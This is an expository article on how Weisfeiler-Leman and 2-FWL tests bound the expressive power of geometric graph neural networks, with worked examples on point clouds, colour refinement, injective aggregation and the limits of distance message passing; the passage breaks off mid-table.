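# Weisfeiler-Leman tests, 2-FWL and the expressive power of geometric graph networks

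## What does it mean for a network to tell two point clouds apart?

A geometric graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a set of points in space, most often the atoms of a molecule, and outputs a property of the whole set, such as the molecule's energy. Like any neural network, it has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match known examples. Chemists and biologists use such networks to predict molecular properties, dock drug candidates to proteins and design antibodies. *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each of these tasks where a geometric network clearly beats an older method.

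Some of these networks give the same output for certain pairs of molecules with different shapes, whatever values the networks' parameters take, so training cannot fix the problem. The expressive power of an architecture (the design of a network, before training sets its parameters) is how well it avoids this failure. Researchers measure it with the Weisfeiler-Leman tests, a family of colouring procedures from graph theory.

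### Point clouds and congruence

A point cloud is a finite set of points in space, possibly with a label on each point, such as the chemical element of an atom. A computer stores the cloud as a list of coordinates, which requires choosing an order for the points and a set of axes. Neither choice affects the molecule. The three atoms of water can be listed in six orders, and each order gives infinitely many coordinate lists, because the molecule can have any position and orientation relative to the axes. All of these lists describe one molecule with one energy. A network that took the raw list as input would have to learn from examples that the lists are equivalent. For this reason, as Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022) recall in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, early work on machine learning for atoms put much effort into descriptions that respect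 the symmetries from the start.

Two point clouds are congruent if some combination of renumbering, rotation, translation and reflection turns one into the other. Whether to allow reflections depends on the use. Hordan, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Neural Networks for Complete Euclidean Graphs*, point out that most biological molecules differ chemically from their mirror images, and Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds*, start from a definition without reflections. Unless stated otherwise, congruence here allows reflections. Subtracting the average position from every point removes the effect of translation.

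A feature is any number or vector that a network computes from the cloud. An invariant feature, such as the distance between two points or the dot product of two vectors, does not change when the cloud rotates. An equivariant feature, such as the vector from one point to another or the cross product of two such vectors, rotates with the cloud. For example, $u=(1,0,0)$ and $v=(0,1,0)$ have dot product 0 and cross product $(0,0,1)$. A quarter turn about the first axis fixes $u$ and sends $v$ to $(0,0,1)$. The dot product is still 0, and the cross product becomes $(0,-1,0)$, which is where the same turn sends $(0,0,1)$. The triple product $(u\times v)\cdot w$ is unchanged by rotation but changes sign under reflection, so it can separate a molecule from its mirror image, which distances cannot do.

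A predicted energy must be invariant, but invariance alone doesn't enable a network to tell molecules apart, since a network that outputs zero for every molecule is also invariant. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) therefore treats the two properties separately. Symmetry determines which inputs must get the same output, but not whether all the others get different ones.

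### Distances fix the shape, up to the numbering

The matrix of distances $d_{ij}$ between every two points of a cloud, with one row and one column per point, does not depend on the choice of axes but keeps all other information about the shape. Boutin and Kemper (2018), in *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?*, state as a well-known fact that if $d_{ij}$ agrees for every $i$ and $j$ in two numbered clouds, some rigid motion (rotation, translation, possibly reflection) carries each point of one to the point with the same number in the other.

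The reason is that distances give angles. Take the last point $p_n$ as the origin. Then

$$(p_i-p_n)\cdot(p_j-p_n)=\tfrac12\left(d_{in}^2+d_{jn}^2-d_{ij}^2\right),$$

so the matrix yields the length of every arrow from $p_n$ and the angle between any two of them. Now rebuild the cloud. Lay one arrow along the first axis. A second arrow has a known length and a known angle to the one already there, so a rotation puts it in a fixed place in the plane of the first two axes. A third arrow, pointing out of that plane, then has just two possible places, and they are mirror images. Once it is down, the dot products of any further arrow with these three fix its coordinates. (A flat cloud needs fewer arrows.)

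We can treat the matrix as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them. The distance graph has an edge between every pair of points, labeled with the distance between them. Practical networks often leave out pairs beyond some cutoff radius.

If two people number the atoms of the same molecule differently, their matrices have the same entries in different places. To show that two matrices belong to different shapes by comparing them directly, we may have to try every way to match their rows. There are $n!$ ways for $n$ points, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for twenty atoms.

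Comparing only the sorted lists of distances, without their positions in the matrix, is enough to tell triangles apart but can fail from four points on. Boutin and Kemper (2018), in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*, show this with two planar clouds that differ in one point. For example, the trapezoid $(0,0),(4,0),(1,1),(3,1)$ becomes a kite when $(3,1)$ is moved to $(1,-1)$, and both have the distances $\sqrt2,\sqrt2,2,\sqrt{10},\sqrt{10},4$. Boutin and Kemper also prove that such failures are rare, so the sorted list identifies most clouds. Polynomials in the distances that ignore the numbering can distinguish all clouds, but a smallest generating set of them has 9 members for four points and 56 for five, and computing one for six points was out of reach when they wrote.

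### One round of message passing

Message passing is a way to use the distance graph without ever choosing a numbering. Each point $i$ carries a feature $h_i$, at the start just its label. One round has three steps:

$$m_{ij}=M(h_i,h_j,d_{ij}),\qquad a_i=\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij},\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=U(h_i,a_i).$$

In each round, point $i$ receives a message $m_{ij}$ from every other point $j$. The network adds up these messages and combines the sum with the point's old feature. The message function $M$ and the update function $U$ are small neural networks shared by all points. After the last round, a pooling step combines the features of all points into one output, using a sum or another operation that ignores order. Congruent clouds always get the same output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms and distances do not depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

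In each round, the update at point $i$ can depend only on that point's own feature and the multiset (an unordered collection that counts repeats) of the pairs $(h_j,d_{ij})$. Networks of this kind are called distance message passing networks, and they include SchNet, a widely used model for molecules.

Take a triangle with sides $AB=3$, $BC=4$, $AC=5$ and no labels on its corners. Let the message between two corners at distance $d$ be the pair $(d,d^2)$, and let the update keep the sum of the messages.

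| Corner | Distances to the other two | Feature after one round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 5 | (8, 34) |
| B | 3 and 4 | (7, 25) |
| C | 4 and 5 | (9, 41) |

Two numbers with sum 8 and sum of squares 34 can only be 3 and 5, so the feature at each corner still determines the two distances from that corner. After one round, the feature at $A$ does not determine the length of the opposite side, $BC$. In the second round, the message from $B$ includes the feature $(7,25)$, which stands for the distances 3 and 4, and the distance 3 from $A$ to $B$, so $BC$ must be 4. The cosine rule then gives the cosine of the angle at $A$ as $(9+25-16)/(2\cdot3\cdot5)=0.6$, so the angle is about 53 degrees. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti trained SchNet on triangles of varying shape, and it predicted their angles although its only geometric input is distances.

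The final pooling can still merge different triangles. Adding up the three features in the table gives $(24,100)$. An isosceles triangle with sides of about 4.58, 4.58 and 2.85 gives the same total, because it has the same perimeter and the same sum of squares. The richer message $(d,d^2,d^3)$ separates the two, since the third total is 432 for the 3-4-5 triangle and about 429.7 for the isosceles one. Three such totals fix the sides of any triangle. So a failure may come from a poor choice of $M$ and $U$, or from the scheme itself, in which case it persists under every choice. Work on expressive power studies the second kind of failure. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that no step merges different multisets, and cites results that neural networks of polynomial size can achieve this.

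Under that assumption, one round of message passing distinguishes the trapezoid from the kite. One tip of the kite has distances $\sqrt2,\sqrt2,4$ to the other points, and no corner of the trapezoid has the same three distances. Message passing retains information about which distances share a point, which the sorted list discards.

### Distinguish, identify, complete

Three terms describe, from weakest to strongest, how well an architecture tells point clouds apart. An architecture *distinguishes* two non-congruent clouds if it can give them different outputs. It *identifies* a cloud if it distinguishes that cloud from every cloud not congruent to it. It is *complete* if it identifies every cloud. For example, a network that outputs the number of points distinguishes any triangle from any square, but the only unlabelled cloud it identifies is the single point.

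An architecture is *generically complete* if this holds for all clouds outside a set of measure zero, which a cloud with random coordinates lands in with probability zero. Hordan and colleagues prove that two rounds of distance message passing are enough for this. After the first round, each point has a list of its distances to the others. If no two points in the cloud share a list, the list identifies the point. In the second round, each point collects its distances to the other points along with their lists. Together these give the whole distance matrix, with each row and column labelled by a point's list. The clouds in which two points share a list have measure zero.

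This theorem covers pairs in which both clouds lie outside the exceptional set. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result: distance message passing can "identify" nearly every cloud, meaning it can tell that cloud from all others, including the exceptional ones.

"Nearly every" is less reassuring than it sounds, because real molecules are not random. Water at rest has two hydrogen atoms with identical lists of distances, so it falls in the exceptional set of the two-round argument. This does no harm for water, since three distances determine a triangle, but nothing guarantees the same for larger symmetric molecules. Hordan and colleagues and Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti both raise a further problem. Practical networks are smooth functions, so a network that gives the same output for two different clouds gives nearly the same output for all the clouds close to either of them, and those neighbours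 do not have measure zero.

### Why completeness matters for approximation

Completeness matters because of its link with universal approximation, the ability to approximate every continuous invariant function as closely as one likes. One direction is easy to prove, namely that a universal architecture must be complete. Suppose that an architecture gives two non-congruent clouds $X$ and $Y$ the same output as each other under all parameters. Some continuous invariant function is 0 at $X$ and 1 at $Y$, for instance the suitably rescaled distance from a cloud to the nearest renumbered and moved copy of $X$. The shared output differs from one of these two values by at least 1/2. Similarly, if the network is meant to predict energy and the energies of $X$ and $Y$ differ, its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of training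 data.

Conversely, a map that tells all non-congruent clouds apart can be used to approximate any continuous invariant function. Let $F$ be a single continuous invariant map, with its parameters fixed, that gives different outputs to any two non-congruent clouds, and let $f$ be any continuous invariant function. If $F(X)=F(Y)$, then $X$ and $Y$ are congruent, so $f(X)=f(Y)$. Therefore $f=g\circ F$ for some function $g$. On a closed and bounded set of clouds, $g$ is continuous, so a feed-forward network can approximate it as closely as one likes. Applying that network to the output of $F$ approximates $f$. Hordan and colleagues give a proof along these lines for point clouds. The equivalence goes back to *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which proved it for ordinary graphs. *On the Expressive Power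 of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) extended it to symmetries such as rotations.

Completeness allows the parameters that separate $X$ from $Y$ to depend on the pair, while the argument just given needs one map that works for all pairs. Dym and colleagues close this small gap for their own architecture by running several copies in parallel with independent random parameters. If the clouds form a set of dimension $\delta$, then $2\delta+1$ copies are enough for almost every choice of parameters. For clouds of twenty points in space with one numerical label each, $\delta=80$, so 161 copies are enough. Joshi and colleagues give a lower bound: a continuous map that separates all clouds of $n$ points in space must output at least $3n-3$ numbers.

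The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them or how big the feed-forward part must be, so they don't guarantee a good model. Incompleteness, however, puts a hard limit on accuracy.

With unlimited computation, completeness is easy to achieve by comparing distance matrices under all $n!$ renumberings. Distance message passing takes far less computation, with about $n^2$ messages per round, but Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti found pairs of clouds in three dimensions that it can never distinguish. Between these two are networks that store a feature for every pair or triple of points, and networks that pass vectors as well as numbers. How many of these additions does a network need to be complete?

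## How do the Weisfeiler-Leman tests limit what a graph network can distinguish?

The Weisfeiler-Leman tests are procedures for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that no renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman (often spelled Lehman) published the original test in 1968. Each test corresponds to a class of graph networks, and if the test can't tell two graphs apart, no network in that class can, whatever its size or training. The tests also work on point clouds, because two point clouds are congruent exactly when their distance graphs are isomorphic. They are easiest to follow on ordinary graphs, where two nodes are either neighbours or not, and distances can be added afterwards as edge labels.

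### Colour refinement

The simplest test is 1-WL, also called colour refinement. It runs on both graphs at once. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its label, or with one common colour if the nodes have no labels. In each round, every node $v$ gets a new colour,

$$c_v^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_v,\ \{\!\{c_u : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\!\}\big),$$

where the double braces denote a multiset. HASH is a table, shared by both graphs, with a fresh colour for each new combination of inputs. So two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour. The rounds stop when the number of colours stops growing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are nodes. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. If the counts agree to the end, the graphs may or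 may not be isomorphic.

For example, the 1-WL test takes two rounds to distinguish two six-node trees that each have one node where three branches meet. The branches have 1, 1 and 3 nodes in the first tree and 1, 2 and 2 in the second. After one round, a node's colour amounts to its degree, the number of neighbours it has. Both trees have one node of degree 3, two of degree 2 and three of degree 1, so their colour counts match. In the second round, the degree-3 nodes get different colours because one has neighbours of degree 1, 1 and 2 and the other has neighbours of degree 1, 2 and 2. This shows that the trees are not isomorphic.

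Colour refinement (1-WL) identifies all trees and almost all graphs, as Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) recall in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*. "Almost all" means that the share of $n$-node graphs on which it fails shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. But if a graph is unlabelled and all its nodes have the same number of neighbours, 1-WL gives every node the same colour in every round. It therefore can't distinguish a hexagon from a pair of separate triangles, since both have six nodes with two neighbours each. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) give a similar case within a single graph in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*. If a graph consists of a triangle and a separate square, all seven nodes get the same colour, so 1-WL can't count triangles.

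For point clouds, each neighbour's colour comes paired with its distance:

$$c_i^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_i,\ \{\!\{(c_j,d_{ij}) : j\neq i\}\!\}\big).$$

This is 1-WL with distances, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose two equilateral triangles with side 1 lie in parallel planes $\sqrt{8/3}\approx1.63$ apart, with their centres aligned and one turned by 60 degrees. Each of the six corners has distances $1,1,\sqrt3,\sqrt3,2$ to the others, as does each corner of a regular hexagon with side 1. The test therefore gives all twelve points the same colour and cannot tell the two clouds apart, although only the hexagon is flat.

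### Why message passing can't beat colour refinement

Morris and colleagues and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved independently that 1-WL is an upper limit for message passing. Write the three steps of a message-passing round, also called a layer, as one function $F_t$:

$$h_v^{(t+1)}=F_t\big(h_v^{(t)},\ \{\!\{h_u^{(t)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\!\}\big).$$

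The claim is that if two nodes, in the same graph or in different graphs, have the same colour after $t$ rounds, then they have the same feature after $t$ layers.

The proof is by induction on $t$. At $t=0$ the claim holds because colours and features both start from the labels. Suppose it holds at $t$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. HASH gives different inputs different colours, so $v$ and $w$ already had the same colour after $t$ rounds, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, nodes with equal colours have equal features at layer $t$, so $v$ and $w$ have the same feature at layer $t$, and their neighbours have the same multiset of features. These are the only inputs to $F_t$, and all nodes share $F_t$, so $v$ and $w$ have the same feature at layer $t+1$.

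If 1-WL fails to separate two graphs, they have equally many nodes of each colour after every round. By the claim, they also have the same multiset of features after every layer, so pooling gives both graphs the same output. The argument works for any $F_t$, so the limit holds for all parameters, any number of layers and any feature size. On the hexagon and the two triangles, for example, every node has the same feature $x_t$ after layer $t$, and the next layer computes $F_t(x_t,\{\!\{x_t,x_t\}\!\})$ for every node of both graphs. The same argument works with distances if we pair each neighbour's colour or feature with its distance, so 1-WL with distances is an upper limit on what distance message passing can distinguish.

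### Which networks reach the limit?

A network can be much weaker than 1-WL, for example if it ignores the neighbours. Xu and colleagues showed that a network is exactly as strong as 1-WL if its layers and its pooling are injective, meaning they never give two different inputs the same output. The proof is the same induction in the opposite direction. If nodes with different colours have different features at layer $t$, then nodes with different colours after round $t+1$ give $F_t$ different inputs, and an injective $F_t$ returns different outputs.

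Common ways of aggregating neighbours' features are often not injective. If one node has one red and one blue neighbour and another has two of each, the mean and maximum of the neighbours' features are the same for both nodes, but the sums can differ. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on graphs of Reddit discussions, where all nodes started with the same feature, networks that took means did no better than random guessing, while networks that took sums did far better. The mean of identical features is the same however many there are, so the networks that took means couldn't tell how many neighbours a node had.

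The network has to transform each feature before adding them up, because different collections of raw features can have the same sum, as in $1+1+1+1+1=2+3$. Assume for now that the possible features can be numbered in a list, such as red as 1, blue as 2, and so on. If no node has more than nine neighbours, the network can map feature number $z$ to $10^{-z}$. Two red neighbours and one blue neighbour then add up to $0.1+0.1+0.01=0.21$, and the digits of the sum give the number of neighbours of each colour. With more neighbours, a larger base works. A small neural network can learn such a function, and Xu and colleagues built their Graph Isomorphism Network on this idea.

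### Colouring pairs of nodes

To separate the hexagon from the two triangles, a test has to record whether two neighbours have a neighbour in common. The 2-FWL test (F for "folklore") does this by giving colours to ordered pairs of nodes, including pairs of a node with itself. The initial colour of $(i,j)$ says whether $i=j$, whether an edge joins them, and which labels they have. Then

$$c_{ij}^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_{ij},\ \{\!\{(c_{iw},c_{wj}) : w \text{ any node}\}\!\}\big).$$

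For each third node $w$, the test records the colours of $(i, w)$ and $(w, j)$ as a pair.

Colour S marks a node paired with itself, E marks a pair with an edge, and N marks a pair of different nodes without an edge. Both graphs start with 6 S pairs, 12 E pairs and 18 N pairs. In the first round, the six choices of $w$ give the following combinations.

| Pairs $(i,j)$ | How many | Combinations from the six choices of $w$ |
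|---|---|---|
| Either graph: a node with itself | 6 in each | SS, EE, EE, NN, NN, NN |
| Hexagon: neighbours | 12 | SE, ES, EN, NE, NN, NN |
| Triangles: neighbours | 12 | SE, ES, EE, NN, NN, NN |
| Hexagon: two steps apart | 12 | SN, NS, EE, EN, NE, NN |
| Hexagon: opposite corners | 6 | SN, NS, EN, EN, NE, NE |
| Triangles: nodes in different triangles | 18 | SN, NS, EN, EN, NE, NE |

Neighbours in a triangle have one EE combination, for the third corner, while neighbours in the hexagon have none, so one round separates the graphs. The hexagon now has four colours and the two triangles have three, which matches the worked example in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022).

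When the initial colour of a pair is the distance between its points, together with any labels, the same round separates the two point clouds that 1-WL with distances cannot distinguish. Two points at distance 1 have a third point at distance 1 from both in the stacked triangles, but not in the flat hexagon.

2-FWL can distinguish the two graphs because it keeps the colours $c_{iw}$ and $c_{wj}$ together for each $w$. 2-WL instead collects two separate multisets for the pair $(i,j)$, one of all the colours $c_{iw}$ and one of all the colours $c_{wj}$. In both graphs, each multiset consists of one S, two E and three N for every pair. So 2-WL records that $i$ and $j$ each have two neighbours, but not whether they share one. Huang and Villar show that 2-WL in effect runs colour refinement separately on the two nodes of a pair, so it is no stronger than 1-WL.

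### Larger tuples and a confusing set of names

Both tests extend to ordered tuples of $k$ nodes, for $k\geq2$. Let $\mathbf v=(v_1,\dots,v_k)$ be a tuple, and let $\mathbf v[m\leftarrow w]$ be the tuple with its $m$-th entry replaced by $w$. The initial colour records which entries are equal, which are neighbours, and their labels. In a distance graph, it records all the distances within the tuple. The update formulas are

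$$k\text{-WL}:\quad c_{\mathbf v}^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_{\mathbf v},\ \{\!\{c_{\mathbf v[1\leftarrow w]} : w\}\!\},\ \dots,\ \{\!\{c_{\mathbf v[k\leftarrow w]} : w\}\!\}\big),$$

$$k\text{-FWL}:\quad c_{\mathbf v}^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_{\mathbf v},\ \{\!\{(c_{\mathbf v[1\leftarrow w]},\dots,c_{\mathbf v[k\leftarrow w]}) : w\}\!\}\big).$$

$k$-WL uses $k$ multisets of single colours, and $k$-FWL uses one multiset of lists of $k$ colours. 1-WL has its own definition because setting $k=1$ in either formula gives a useless test, in which each node collects the colours of all nodes regardless of edges.

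For $k\geq2$, $k$-FWL separates exactly the same graphs as $(k+1)$-WL. 2-FWL is therefore as strong as 3-WL, although it stores colours for pairs of nodes rather than triples. Yang (2026) stresses in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that the equivalence applies only to the final verdicts, so the colours need not match round by round.

Cai and colleagues use the name "$k$-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman method" for $k$-FWL. Hordan and colleagues, like several other geometric papers, also use "$k$-WL" for $k$-FWL. Most papers on learning with ordinary graphs use "$k$-WL" for a different test.

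| Test | Usual name in graph learning | Name in Cai and colleagues and in several geometric papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with the two colours for each $w$ kept together | 2-FWL (as strong as 3-WL) | 2-WL |
| Triples, with the three colours for each $w$ kept together | 3-FWL (as strong as 4-WL) | 3-WL |
| Pairs, with two separate multisets | 2-WL (as strong as 1-WL) | none |

"2-WL" can therefore refer to a test no better than colour refinement or to one that is strictly better. The name 2-FWL is unambiguous, but readers need the update formula to tell which test an author means by "2-WL".

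### Networks that store features for tuples

The induction for message passing also works for tuples. Suppose a network keeps a feature $h_{ij}$ for every pair and updates it by

$$h_{ij}^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_{ij},\ \sum_w M(h_{iw},h_{wj})\Big).$$

Pairs with the same 2-FWL colour always have the same feature, because the update uses only information that the test also uses. If the sum and $U$ are injective, pairs with different colours also have different features. So these networks can distinguish no more than 2-FWL can, and those with an injective sum and $U$ distinguish just as much. The same holds for $k$-WL and $k$-FWL with the corresponding networks on $k$-tuples.

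Morris and colleagues proposed the first networks of this type for graph learning. To save memory, they gave features to unordered sets of $k$ nodes instead of ordered tuples. A year later, *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019) proved that a family of networks on $k$-tuples is at least as powerful as $k$-WL. These networks are built from linear layers for which renumbering the nodes only reorders the output. The paper also introduced a much simpler network for pairs with the power of 2-FWL. It treats the pair features as matrices with one row and one column per node. Each layer applies small neural networks to each entry and then multiplies two of the resulting matrices.

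Matrix multiplication fits the 2-FWL update because the entry $(i,j)$ of a product $PQ$ is $\sum_w P_{iw}Q_{wj}$, where each term combines the entries for $(i,w)$ and $(w,j)$ with the same third node $w$. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every edge and 0 elsewhere. The entry $(i,j)$ of $A^2$ is the number of common neighbours of $i$ and $j$. The sum of these entries over all ordered pairs joined by an edge is 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the hexagon, so one multiplication distinguishes the two graphs.

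One product generally doesn't determine the whole multiset of colour pairs, but several products do. Suppose each colour is a single number. With $P_{iw}=c_{iw}^a$ and $Q_{wj}=c_{wj}^b$, the product gives $\sum_w c_{iw}^a\,c_{wj}^b$. These sums, for all powers with $a+b\leq n$, determine the multiset of pairs $(c_{iw},c_{wj})$. Maron and colleagues prove this for vector colours too, and replace the powers with small neural networks that approximate them. *Chaining 2-FWL GNNs for Combinatorial Graph Alignment* (2025) shows that a slightly simpler multiplication layer has the same expressive power, up to a constant factor in the number of layers and the size of the features.

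Both formulas also work when edges carry values such as distances. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Distance Matrix Enough for Geometric Deep Learning?*, apply them to point clouds by giving each $k$-tuple an initial feature computed from its points' labels and pairwise distances.

### No fixed k is enough for all graphs

Larger $k$ gives a stronger test, but no fixed $k$ is enough for all graphs. Cai and colleagues proved that for every $k$ there are non-isomorphic graphs that $k$-FWL can't separate, and that for graphs with $n$ nodes the required $k$ can grow in proportion to $n$. In the 1980s researchers had reasons to hope that a fixed $k$ would be enough, or at least a $k$ that grows only as $\log n$. A fixed $k$ would have given a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism, since running $k$-FWL to the end takes about $n^{k+1}\log n$ steps.

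The construction starts from a connected graph $T$ and replaces each node with a small gadget. For a node with three edges, the gadget has a pair of outer nodes $a_m,b_m$ for each edge $m=1,2,3$, and four middle nodes. Each middle node is linked to one node from each pair, and the number of $a$'s it is linked to must be even (zero or two). Because of this rule, a symmetry of the gadget can swap $a_m$ with $b_m$ for two of the edges, but never for one or three.

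For each edge of $T$, the construction links the two gadgets at its ends, $a$ to $a$ and $b$ to $b$. A second graph is the same except for one twisted edge, which links $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$. Node labels prevent a renumbering from mixing up different gadgets. Swapping $a$ and $b$ at one end of the twisted edge straightens it, but the gadget must then also swap a pair on another edge, which becomes twisted. So renumbering can move the twist but can't remove it, and the two graphs are not isomorphic.

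The proof that $k$-FWL can't detect the twist uses a game between two players. One marks up to $k+1$ nodes and tries to expose a difference between the graphs, and the other tries to keep the marked parts looking alike. Cai and colleagues show that $k$-FWL separates two graphs exactly when the first player can force a win. Here the second player wins by moving the twist away from the marks. This works as long as the marked gadgets don't cut $T$ into small pieces, because the twist can then stay in the one large connected piece that remains. Some graphs $T$ break into small pieces only when the number of marked gadgets is proportional to the size of $T$, so for these $k$ must also grow in proportion to the size of $T$. However, a different algorithm can tell the two graphs apart in linear time.

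The game has an equivalent in logic. $k$-FWL cannot distinguish two graphs exactly when they agree on every sentence with at most $k+1$ variables, where a sentence may use phrases such as "there are at least 17 nodes such that". "There are three nodes, all neighbours of one another" uses three variables, so 2-FWL always detects whether a graph has a triangle. 1-WL is limited to sentences with two variables, none of which can express this.

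2-FWL cannot distinguish the $4\times4$ rook graph from the Shrikhande graph. The nodes of the rook graph are the squares of a $4\times4$ chessboard, and edges join squares in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph also has 16 nodes with six neighbours each. In both graphs, any two nodes have exactly two common neighbours, whether or not they are neighbours themselves. These numbers determine how often each combination such as EE or EN occurs in the first round, so 2-FWL never refines its initial colours. Yang notes that the rook graph has eight groups of four mutually neighbouring nodes (the rows and the columns), while the Shrikhande graph has none. A logical sentence with four variables can express this difference, so 3-FWL separates the two graphs.

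Such failures carry over to point clouds if the space has enough dimensions. If vertices joined by an edge are placed at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 1.01, each of the two graphs becomes a cloud of sixteen points in 15 dimensions, and 2-FWL can't separate the two clouds. In three dimensions, sixteen points can't have only two different distances among them. The limits for abstract graphs therefore need not apply in three dimensions, where 2-FWL is complete.

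### When colours are real numbers

HASH can give a distinct colour to every distinct input, but a network has to encode each multiset in a feature of fixed size. The method with decimal digits needs a list of all possible features, which can't exist when the features are real numbers such as distances. A continuous aggregation function must output at least $nd$ numbers to be injective on multisets of $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each.

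Sums of powers are injective on real numbers, but the polynomials of Maron and colleagues need very many outputs. For 20 vectors with four entries they use $\binom{24}{4}=10{,}626$. A neural network that only approximates these polynomials could still merge some multisets. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, proved that an ordinary one-layer network can do the job exactly, with far fewer outputs:

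$$\{\!\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}\!\}\ \mapsto\ \sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(Ax_i+b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is applied to each entry separately and must be analytic and non-polynomial, like tanh or the sigmoid. With $2nd+1$ outputs, almost every choice of $A$ and $b$ makes the sum injective on all multisets of up to $n$ vectors. For 20 vectors with four entries, that is 161 outputs, and at least 80 are necessary.

The proof has two steps. First, for any two different multisets, some row of parameters gives different sums. Otherwise their sums would be equal for every function that a neural network can approximate, and so for every continuous function, which is only possible if the multisets are equal. Second, a finite number of random rows is enough to distinguish all pairs at once. A pair of multisets has $2nd$ coordinates. Each random row lowers the dimension of the set of pairs that still have equal sums by at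 least one, so none remain after $2nd+1$ rows.

The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, doesn't satisfy the condition on $\sigma$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and if 0.9 and 1.1 lie on the same linear piece, $\{\!\{1,1\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{0.9,1.1\}\!\}$ give the same sum. Every fixed ReLU network therefore gives some different multisets the same sum, although for any given pair there is a ReLU network that separates it. In practice the difference is small. Amir and colleagues compared networks with 1-WL on 600 graphs. With tanh, the network always found the same groups of nodes as 1-WL, even with one number per node. With ReLU, it differed on 17 graphs with one number per node, on 5 with fifty, and on none with a hundred.

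Injective sums can still give nearly equal outputs for different inputs. In the same experiment, the features of different nodes were typically about 0.1 apart, but the closest were only about $10^{-7}$ apart. For a smooth function $f$, the sums for $\{\!\{x,x\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{x-\varepsilon,x+\varepsilon\}\!\}$ differ by about $f''(x)\,\varepsilon^2$. If the points move by 0.001, the output changes by about a millionth, which is easily lost in rounding or noise. Amir and colleagues prove that no such sum can keep outputs apart in proportion to the distance between inputs, and they point to aggregation by sorting as an alternative. Sverdlov's message-passing network does keep graphs apart in this way, and it is as powerful as 1-WL.

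If the bounds were applied layer by layer, the feature size would grow as $(n-1)^T$ over $T$ layers, because each point collects the features of the $n-1$ others and the output must have at least $n-1$ times as many numbers as each input. With twenty points and three layers, that is a factor of 6,859. Hordan and colleagues avoid this growth by noting that all features are functions of the points' $3n$ coordinates. The features therefore form a set of dimension at most $3n$, however long the vectors are, and $6n+1$ numbers per feature are enough in every layer. For twenty points, that is 121 numbers.

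## Which point clouds does message passing on distances confuse?

If 1-WL with distances can't separate two point clouds, a message passing network on distances can't either, so we can look for the network's failures by running the test. In each round, a point collects the colour of every other point, paired with the distance to it.

The standard network of this kind is SchNet. In its interaction step, entry $q$ of the feature vector of atom $i$ becomes

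$$\xi_{iq}^{\text{new}}=\sum_{j}\xi_{jq}\,W_q(d_{ij}),$$

where each $W_q$ is a learned function of the distance. The sum depends only on the neighbours' features and distances, so the limit applies. It also holds for molecular graph convolutions, another early model for molecules, and for the invariant version of EGNN, a popular network whose messages use squared distances, as Sverdlov, Rosen and Dym (2025), in *Toward bilipshiz geometric models*, point out. It does not hold for networks that also use angles or pass vectors, because the test has no such information.

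Before 2022, the known failures of these networks on point clouds depended on a distance cutoff, and adding longer distances to the graph separated the clouds. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti then found pairs of clouds that these networks confuse even when the graph contains every distance.

### Six points of an icosahedron

The simplest example comes from a 2023 paper on distance matrices by Li and colleagues. Let $\varphi=(1+\sqrt5)/2\approx1.618$ be the golden ratio, which satisfies $\varphi^2=\varphi+1$, and let $u=(0,1,\varphi)$ and $v=(0,-1,\varphi)$. Cloud A consists of $\pm u$, $\pm v$ and $\pm w$ with $w=(\varphi,0,1)$. Cloud B has the same $\pm u$ and $\pm v$, but $w=(1,\varphi,0)$.

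All twelve points have squared length $1+\varphi^2=\varphi+2$, so two points with dot product $t$ are at distance $\sqrt{2(\varphi+2)-2t}$. The distance is 2 if $t=\varphi$ and $2\varphi\approx3.236$ if $t=-\varphi$.

| Points | Dot product in A | Distance in A | Dot product in B | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | $\varphi$ | 2 | $\varphi$ | 2 |
| $u$ and $w$ | $\varphi$ | 2 | $\varphi$ | 2 |
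| $v$ and $w$ | $\varphi$ | 2 | $-\varphi$ | $2\varphi$ |

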